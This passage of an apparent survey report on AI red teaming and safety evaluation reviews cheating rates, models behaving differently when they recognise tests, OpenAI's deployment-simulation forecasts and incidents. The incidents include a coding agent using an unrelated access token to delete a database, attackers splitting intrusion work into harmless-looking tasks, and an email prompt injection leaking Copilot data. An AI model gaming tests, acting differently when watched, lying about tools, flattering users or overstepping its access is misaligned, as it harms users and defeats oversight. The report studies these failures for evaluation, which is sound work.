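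Real work also includes tasks that offer no shortcut. If only one task in fifty offered an opening like those in the test, and the agent never cheated otherwise, a score of 62.8 percent would mean cheating on about 1.3 percent of tasks in real work. Anthropic makes the same point about Petri, whose scores depend on how many seeds could plausibly bring out a behaviour. It calls that number "largely arbitrary" and advises readers to compare models instead of taking the scores at face value.

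Even comparisons between models can change with the scenarios. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same score on Gray Swan's test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used another set of scenarios and found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 percent. The two results may not conflict, because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's test runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent and could hide a large difference between the models. But a buyer who saw only one of the tests would get an impression of how the models compare that depended on which test it was.

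Measured rates of cheating also depend on how researchers count. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1 percent of passes involved cheating. An earlier NIST audit had found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs from Cybench, a set of such tasks. Part of the gap arises because Kouremetis's figure is a share of passes, while NIST's is a share of all logs. Models passed in 41.5 percent of runs and passed honestly in 26.1 percent, so passes by cheating made up 15.4 percent of all runs, which is still about fifty times NIST's figure. Stricter instructions reduced the models' overall tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, although four models cheated more when told not to.

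The UK AI Security Institute defines cheating as any action that the rules ban or that falls outside the task. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of its 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 percent of its 475, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

Whether an agent cheats can also depend on the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A low cheating rate for an agent working alone is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a team.

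Gray Swan's results are still useful. Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat more than GPT-6.2 Astra on all but a very unusual mix of work. Gray Swan also publishes its data for each environment, so customers who know what their agents will do can weight the environments themselves instead of using the plain average. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, although it also sells private ones to AI developers.

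### Scenarios from outside the company

Public exercises are meant to widen the range of harms testers look for. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue that a company's own red team tends to favour the company's categories of harm over those users might name. They describe three exercises run by the non-profit Humane Intelligence in late 2024.

The first exercise was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to get harmful advice from a meal planner, false information from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide. For the second, the organisers picked testers from the 30 highest scorers and had them attack office software at a security conference. In the third, run with the Singapore government, testers looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages.

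These exercises brought in people whom a developer might not have hired, and the one in Singapore supplied data for new benchmarks. But the organisers chose the scenarios or categories beforehand. In the first exercise, participants tried to produce as many violations as they could, which encourages repeating whatever works. Choosing the next team from the top scorers favours people who are good at getting models to misbehave over people who notice unfamiliar harms. The second exercise asked its testers whether the official list of risks was useful, which is a more direct way to find gaps. The paper gives almost no figures for what anyone found, so it doesn't show that the public discovered harms missing from developers' lists.

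The 2022 crowd study offers better evidence that such gaps exist, because reviewers who sorted attacks using 20 labels often chose "Other". Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining open-ended attacks with a prepared list, since each can catch what the other misses.

Petri's developers have tried to fill gaps by adding seeds. The second version added 70 to the existing 111, including scenarios in which several agents collude and one in which the target can call on another model that has no safety training. Outsiders can also contribute seeds. A larger library will probably find more kinds of failure, but Anthropic did not report how many failures only the new seeds found.

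### Graders and severity

A person who checks a grader's work can also be wrong. The grader on peralice's benchmark correctly marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating. The marks first looked like false alarms because the model's explanations of its solutions sounded honest, and a reviewer in a hurry would have overruled them. A closer look showed that the numbers in those explanations did not match the ones in its code.

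Asking models whether they cheated is also unreliable. In tests by the UK's AISI, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids some of these errors by building a detectable shortcut into each task. If the agent takes the shortcut, a program can record it without judging what the agent meant. This should make the count for that shortcut much more reliable, but detecting cheating that nobody planned for still requires a grader. Petri's use of three judges is a more general remedy, which reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks but not of mistakes that all three make.

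Few of these scores indicate how much damage a failure would do. An agent that deletes another team's file and one that quietly edits its own test score each count as one case of cheating. Users' complaints give some idea of the range of damage. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection by Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated 40.7 percent of them as causing no real damage and 3.4 percent as severe. Only 6 percent were about cheating of the kind Gray Swan tests, while 43.4 percent were about agents that did more than they should have. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many sessions had no problems, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. They suggest that a test of cheating covers a small part of what bothers users.

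### When the model recognises the test

An audit is misleading if the model behaves well only because it has noticed the audit. In one of peralice's scenarios, adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. These were quick experiments that peralice calls very tentative, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop as large as Fable 5.2's.

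Anthropic has responded mainly by making its scenarios more realistic. It distinguishes cues that a scenario needs, such as giving the model unusual authority, from avoidable ones, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a trap that is too obvious. A filter now checks each of the auditor's messages before the target sees it and sends it back for a rewrite if it seems unrealistic. Researchers also added names, places and background to the seeds by hand so that the auditor had less to invent.

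They tested both changes on ten models. On Claude models, the rewritten seeds alone reduced the rate at which the target said it was being tested by a median of 21.7 percent, the filter alone by 37.2 percent, and the two together by 47.3 percent. These are relative reductions, so a model that said it was being tested in 40 percent of transcripts would still say so in about 21 percent with both changes. The measure covers only what the model says. Anthropic expects unspoken recognition to fall too but has no firm evidence of how much.

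For most models, the rate of bad behaviour stayed about the same. That could mean the models had not been hiding much, or that they still recognised the test without saying so. One behaviour, taking drastic action without being asked, became less common in several models. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that the more realistic scenarios had hidden the temptation so well that some models never noticed it, so a lower rate of this behaviour did not mean a model was better behaved.

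Testers can therefore reduce how often models recognise tests without knowing how much recognition remains. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, reports signs in 43 percent of audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card barely estimates how the model's behaviour changed as a result, or in which direction. The direction isn't obvious, because a model can misread a test's purpose. According to Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game one test of whether it would deliberately underperform, but in about 70 percent of those samples it was completely wrong about what the testers were measuring.

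Dish, a newer addition to Petri, runs the audit with the instructions and surrounding software that the model would have in real use. This partly answers the complaint by Majumdar and colleagues that red teams study the model and neglect the system around it. But the users are still simulated, and a model may learn to tell them from real ones. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic says one limit of its assessment is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

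## Pre-release forecasts checked against real use

Few published tests include a count of how often, after release, users encountered the failures the testers had looked for. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI published an exception, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then checked the forecasts against real conversations.

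### Replaying old conversations to a new model

Their method, deployment simulation, starts with conversations that users have already had with the current model. The team picks user messages from them at random and deletes everything after each one. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of failure that nobody is tracking yet, and the team adds them to its list. Graders (GPT-5 Thinking, with separate instructions for each kind of failure) count the failures, and the resulting rates are the forecast. After release, the same graders count failures in the new model's real replies.

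This is a form of operational testing that uses last month's users as a proxy for next month's. The method covers only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would react to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-5 was only the starting point, so the forecasts cover the three later releases. The team tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven involve content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine involve conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

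All of this traffic came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, the coding agent Codex, and use of the models through OpenAI's API. The results may not hold for those uses or for other companies' models.

### Two rival forecasts

One rival was a test that OpenAI already used in its system cards. Challenging Prompts is a fixed set of real conversations in which earlier models had responded badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on this set do not represent average traffic, so Williams and colleagues had to convert them. For each category, they fitted the line

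log q = α log x + β

where x is the share of Challenging Prompts on which a model failed and q is its failure rate in real use. They had only three earlier models to fit it to, which is very little data for a line with two unknowns. The test also covers only nine of the 20 categories, all of them about content.

The other method used for comparison needs no testing and assumes that each failure will occur at the same rate in the new model as in the last one.

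### Predicting which failures would increase

The simplest forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues focused on cases in which the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, and there were 13 of these in the nine categories that both methods cover. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in seven. The table also shows results for all nine categories regardless of the size of the change.

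| Release | Large changes | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right | Simulation right, all nine | Challenging Prompts right, all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 13 | 12 | 7 | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The gap of five cases comes from two categories, extremism (three cases) and help with violent crime (two). No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the Challenging Prompts score stayed at zero and predicted no change, which the paper counts as wrong. That seems fair, since a test that every model passes can't predict a change in real use. Without extremism, though, simulation would be right in nine cases out of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven. When the real rate changed by less than 1.5-fold, simulation was right in eight cases out of 14 and Challenging Prompts in nine,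 so neither did much better than guessing.

GPT-5.4 is the only release for which the team fixed its forecasts before seeing the outcomes. On that release, the two methods did equally well over all nine categories taken together, but simulation did better on the large changes.

Simulation also gives a numerical rate. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was 1.5-fold, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. Across all three releases and 20 categories, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some failures are always far more common than others, so any sensible forecast would also correlate strongly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the paper's figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for using GPT-5.2's rates as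 the forecast.

### The test that simulation did not pass

Before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations, the team registered its hypotheses publicly. The main one was that simulation would beat the assumption of no change. They scored each forecast with

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of failures among N real replies. The loss is smaller when the forecast makes the real count less surprising. Simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The test gave a p-value of 0.66, which is no support for the hypothesis.

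A few categories decided the result. The rates below are failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2's real rate (the "no change" forecast) | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
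| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which the other forecast by definition could not predict. But simulation also greatly underestimated fabricated facts, which offset that advantage almost exactly, so the overall difference in accuracy between the two forecasts came down to calculator hacking.

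Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better where it mattered more. Its error was smaller than the no-change forecast's in eight of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, and in only three of the other nine. But the comparison is partly circular, because the no-change forecast is by definition off by at least 1.5-fold in the first group and by less in the second. Any method with a typical error of about 1.5-fold would tend to beat it in the first group and lose to it in the second. A developer also can't know before release which group a failure will fall into.

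The forecasts went through three versions. The team registered the first on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two errors that had each made a rival forecast look worse than it was.

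| Version | Beat "no change" | p-value | Beat Challenging Prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| After release, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The forecasts OpenAI had before the release therefore didn't clearly beat either rival. The final p-value against Challenging Prompts is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but the paper says it should not count as confirmation, because the team made the corrections after seeing the results.

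### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic over these releases. The team's audit later found it in simulated GPT-5.1 conversations. The old conversations didn't have to contain the behaviour, because it arose in the new model's replies.

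This part of the method resembles exploratory red teaming, because the auditor looks for anything unusual instead of a failure named in advance. But it has succeeded only once, on a fairly common failure that the team already knew about. For GPT-5.4, the audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. If the audit never misses a failure that appears at least ten times, and there are at most ten new kinds of failure to find, this result rules out any new kind that occurs in more than about one in 35,000 replies.

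Calculator hacking also produced the largest error for GPT-5.4, with a real rate about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the current method.

To find the cause, the team had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own users and from GPT-5.2's users. Differences between GPT-5.4's simulated and real replies to its own users must come from flaws in the simulation, while differences between the two sets of simulated replies must come from changes in what users wrote. Flaws in the simulation caused most of the largest errors, and without them the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects that the software it used to generate replies differed from the software that serves real users, and has since fixed this.

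The fix seems to have helped. In July 2026, the GPT-5.6 card reported a median error of 1.2-fold when OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on messages from GPT-5.5's own users. That check covered disallowed content but not calculator hacking, and it left out changes in what users write, which also matter. In the median category, failure rates varied more during one model's time in service than between successive models, although OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions may explain part of that. Using only the most recent conversations might therefore improve the forecasts.

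OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) included forecasts for that model and called the method "still experimental". By July, improvements had changed the simulation so much that OpenAI could not fairly compare those forecasts with real use. The July card added forecasts that can be checked later, including a 40 percent rise in disallowed sexual content with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the comparison shows about red teaming

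The study compares a sample of ordinary conversations with Challenging Prompts, a fixed set of hard cases known from past failures. It didn't search for new exploits against GPT-5.4 or map the model's behaviour under a planned range of conditions, so it doesn't show whether exploit-seeking or exploratory red teaming better predicts real failures.

Developers often keep the exploits that red teams find and run them again on each new model. Such a set has the same weakness as Challenging Prompts. GPT-5.1 produced disallowed sexual content about minors on 8.7 percent of the relevant prompts and GPT-5.2 on only 0.9 percent, but the rate in real use fell much less, from 9.4 to 7.2 per 100,000 replies. GPT-5.2 failed on 7.7 percent of the prompts about non-violent crime, and GPT-5.4 passed them all. The fitted line then implied a real rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4, hardly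 lower than before. The likely reason, as with other fixed tests, is that developers had already worked on the failures in the set, though Williams and colleagues did not check this.

Grading can also distort results on a small set of hard cases. GPT-5.5 seemed to do worse than GPT-5.4 on hate, scoring 86.8 percent compared with 94.3 percent. OpenAI found that the failures came from requests to translate offensive text, which OpenAI's rules allow.

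The study counted failures across all the sampled traffic, which is mostly ordinary use, and gave a mild insult the same weight as a dangerous one within its category. A determined attacker might therefore find GPT-5.4 easier or harder to break than GPT-5.2 without any visible change in the failure rates. OpenAI describes simulation as a complement to red teaming, not a replacement.

### Whether the models could tell

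Williams and colleagues also looked for signs that GPT-5.2 recognised the simulation as a test. They used a separate copy of the model to classify whether each conversation came from a test, and they searched the model's written reasoning for mentions of being tested or monitored.

| Sign | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model classed the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
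| Reasoning mentioned grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |
| Reasoning said that its alignment was being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |

The simulated conversations were almost as hard to recognise as real ones. A reply under *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the forum post that announced the paper, suggests that rates were slightly lower in simulation because tool errors and other surprises make models suspect a test.

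The figures for traditional tests are less alarming than they look. These tests include mathematics competition problems and coding exercises, and the copy relied largely on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. A model can also recognise an exam and still answer it honestly. The group left out Challenging Prompts, which consists of real conversations, so awareness of the test is probably not why that set gave weaker forecasts.

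Simulation is harder for agents because their work depends on files, websites and other systems that change. Letting an untested model act on live systems would also be dangerous, so OpenAI has another language model generate the tools' responses. In a first trial on its employees' coding sessions, a judge shown a real and a simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. The rate rose to 49.5 percent, close to chance, once the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services.

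Newer models may show more awareness of being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags. Test awareness is therefore less likely to be the only reason Astra did better, although a model's written reasoning may not reveal such awareness. Because OpenAI compared two simulations, the result also doesn't show whether either one accurately forecast behaviour in later use.

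### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the company tested whether WildChat could replace them. This public collection contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, when volunteers used older OpenAI models for free in exchange for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues had each of the three newer models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

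Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than forecasts from recent private data, but still useful. Their average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for the private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*. The WildChat rates correlated with the real rates at 0.65, and 95 percent of the forecasts were within about elevenfold of the real rate. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking occurred at similar rates in the WildChat test and in real use, although the WildChat conversations are older than the behavior. Forecast errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, than for the others.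 Most WildChat conversations are short, and in 3 percent of the sample the user only said hello.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, Anthropic's automated audit. They collected replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores, and the two methods ranked them in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97.

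This comparison is the closest this report comes to a field check on exploratory testing. Petri puts models in invented, high-stakes situations, yet its ranking of models closely matched one based on everyday chat. This may mean that exploratory audits find faults that also appear in ordinary use. Sheahan and Carroll suggest more cautiously that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as invented facts and poor judgement about refusals, rather than the rare dangers it was built to find. Newer models also tended to do better on both measures, which would produce some agreement by itself. Neither ranking used real failure rates, which OpenAI has only for its own models.

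### From the worst prompts to rare failures

Replaying conversations can't reveal failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the practical limit at about one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10 percent chance of including it. A service that handled a billion conversations a day would produce about a hundred such failures in that time.

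In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict such failures before any had occurred. For each prompt in a small test, they measured the probability, often tiny, that it gets a harmful answer. The highest probabilities tend to grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases, so a tester can extrapolate to larger numbers of prompts.

They first convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Then they take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line,

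log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, and a is negative because high scores are rare. Among n prompts, the worst should score about as high as the top 1/n of all prompts. Setting S to 1/n gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

and converting back gives the probability for the worst prompt, p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))). The straight line is not arbitrary. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory shows that the highest values in many different distributions follow this pattern.

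Suppose a is −5 and the worst of 100 prompts has a 0.01 percent chance of producing a harmful answer. The formula gives 0.3 percent for the worst of 1,000 prompts, 2.6 percent for the worst of 10,000 and about 10 percent for the worst of 100,000. A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would probably see no failures and might conclude the model was safe.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. For each subject, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts. The team made forecasts from as few as 100 of them and checked these against up to 90,000 others. To save computing time, it mostly measured the chance that the target model would produce one particular sentence containing forbidden information. When the team used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, its forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of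 ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all the sample sizes and models it tried, the figure was 72 percent.

A factor of ten is a loose standard, and some forecasts were off by much more, with an average error of about 50-fold. The probabilities were mostly very small, though, and the forecasts were too low only 34 percent of the time, so the errors more often led to excess caution. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts, not just the worst ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time.

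The team also ran a smaller test that looked for the forbidden information anywhere in the model's answers. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

None of this involved real users. The test prompts and the "deployment" prompts came from the same generator, so the experiment tested only the effect of scale. Real attackers change their prompts when they fail, which the method doesn't model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports similar success in forecasting the worst of a set of unseen prompts, but it has the same limitation. Its 7,725 prompts were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and it used 30 percent of them to forecast the rest.

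Jones and colleagues see forecasting from sampled prompts and searching for exploits as having opposite weaknesses. An optimised attack may reveal a failure too rare to occur in practice, or may miss a common one by searching in the wrong place. A forecast avoids both problems only if future prompts resemble the sample.

Forecasts can also help red teams decide how to spend a fixed budget. In a final experiment, a red team had to choose between a cheap attacking model and a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt. Using forecasts from the first few hundred prompts, it chose the attacker that would find the worse failure 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the model that was more often the right choice. When the choice changed the worst prompt's probability more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

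## Failures that reached users and what testing had shown

OpenAI's forecasts dealt with failures common enough to count, but the failures that make the news are usually single events. The table summarizes six cases, including whether the failure needed an attacker, what relevant tests the developer had published, whether testers had found the problem, and whether anyone acted in time.

| Failure | Attacker needed? | Relevant tests published beforehand | Had testers found it? | Did anyone act in time? |
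|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT flatters its users, April 2025 | No | None known | Partly | No |
| Grok posts antisemitic remarks, July 2025 | Not always | None known | Not known | No |
| A coding agent deletes a company's database, April 2026 | No | A system card | Similar behaviour, yes | No |
| Spies use Claude to break into networks, September 2025 | Yes | General tests of misuse | Not known | Only after some break-ins |
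| An email can make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, 2025 | Yes | None known | Yes, after release | Yes |
| Thieves use Binance's internal AI tool, October 2026 | Yes | None known | Not known | No |

### The flattering ChatGPT update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good sense. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

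A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the update had passed testing. Results on the fixed tests of ability, personality and usefulness generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

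The trial was good operational testing in one respect, since its inputs came from people using ChatGPT as they normally would. But its measure of success was what those people liked, based on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Someone who enjoys being flattered may give the flattery a thumbs-up, so a failure could register as a success. A larger trial would have measured the same preferences more precisely without correcting this error.

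The training had a similar weakness. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

The only warning came from expert testers, OpenAI employees who talk to each new model to get a sense of how it behaves, in sessions they call "vibe checks". Some testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed this unease against the good results from the trial and launched the update, which it later described as the wrong call.

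These sessions were open-ended like exploratory red teaming, but they lacked a planned set of conditions. OpenAI could have taken some conditions from its own Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the document had an entire section against sycophancy. A tester could have turned that section into scenarios, as Rahn and colleagues later did with Anthropic's constitution, and compared the old and new versions of the model.

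Exploit-seeking red teaming would probably have helped less, because a team looking for forbidden content would have had no reason to record a model praising a bad business plan. OpenAI uses red teams for its most advanced models and for risky new features, but it did not say whether this update was red-teamed. After the launch, the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator said he had used an exploit to extract the model's hidden instructions. He compared them with those in place after the update was withdrawn to look for a cause of the flattery. If his account is right, the exploit helped to diagnose an ordinary failure, though OpenAI's explanation focused on training.

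According to OpenAI, many more people were also asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Flattery can do the most harm in these conversations, and tests built around the previous year's use would have given them too little weight.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch even when user trials looked good. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and hallucination mostly to track progress.

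### Grok and the outdated instruction

Late on July 7, 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI changed the software around Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Over the next 16 hours, by Maginative's count, Grok repeatedly posted antisemitic remarks. It praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025).

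xAI blamed an outdated instruction in Grok's system prompt, the standing text that tells a chatbot how to behave. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that the instruction led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, including extremist ones.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that some of Grok's replies contained Nazi references that users had not prompted. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which suggests that people manipulated it, but that would not explain these replies. An extremist could influence Grok just by posting on X for other people to read, which had much the same effect as a prompt injection even if the extremist didn't intend it.

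xAI seems to have published no tests of the change, and it is not known whether it ran any. Either kind of red teaming would probably have found the problem, provided the testers used the new instructions. Even if Grok had replied with antisemitic remarks to only one in a hundred hostile posts, a tester would very probably have seen one within 300 replies. Earlier tests of the same model with different instructions would have been little help.

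xAI blamed the instruction and not the underlying model, but Musk wrote on July 12 that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt and that too much "garbage" was coming from the model itself. Both explanations could be partly true, since an instruction to imitate extremists does more damage if the model readily writes like them. xAI removed the old code, rebuilt the system and published the new system prompt.

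### The agent that deleted a database

In April 2026, an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

The agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 inside the coding tool Cursor. Botcrawl, summarising the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says that the agent had trouble with a login while working on a test system. With no attacker involved, it searched files unrelated to its task, found an access token for the company's cloud provider, and used the token to delete the wrong storage volume.

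Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, had already described a similar case from internal use, in which the model lacked the right login and used someone else's access token instead of asking. Published findings came closer to describing this failure in advance than any of the other five. The system card's finding also concerned ordinary work rather than an exploit.

Anthropic disclosed the behaviour and released the model. That may have been reasonable, because the harm the behaviour does depends heavily on what the agent can reach. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that Crane blamed a series of failures in the AI tools, the cloud provider's design and the handling of credentials. A test of the model alone could show that it sometimes uses tokens it shouldn't, but only a test of PocketOS's own setup could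 show that one such token would let it delete the backups too.

### Spies who posed as security testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

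The spies claimed to work for legitimate security companies and told Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. They also split the operation into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. Any test that grades one response at a time could miss the break-in, because a grader could correctly mark every response as harmless.

Anthropic did not say whether its red teams had tried this approach, but it knew about the general danger. In June 2025, it had found someone using Claude in earlier intrusions, in which people were much more closely involved. Anthropic had expected such abilities to grow but was struck by how quickly they did.

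Monitoring exposed the campaign once the activity had gone on long enough to trigger detection, but by then the spies had already entered some organisations. Anthropic spent ten days working out the campaign's extent while banning accounts and notifying victims, then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks.

Claude also exaggerated many of its findings to the spies and made some up, a problem familiar from ordinary use. It reported credentials that did not work, for instance, and the group had to check its results because of such errors. An exploratory report that recorded invented answers would have been relevant, even though the incident required an attacker. A jailbreak report that counted only whether Claude complied would have overstated how much useful help the spies got.

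### The email that could make Copilot leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed a flaw in it that they called EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later read that email while answering an unrelated question, it could send internal data to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything.

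This was exploit-seeking work. The researchers privately told Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and said no customers had been harmed. Microsoft already had a filter meant to stop injected instructions, so it had anticipated this kind of attack. The working exploit proved that an attacker could get past the filter and the other defences together.

The fix prevented a serious theft only if criminals would otherwise have found the same flaw, which is impossible to know. Attackers only ever use a small share of ordinary software flaws, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming they would have found this one.

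### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group and that North Korea denied the accusation.

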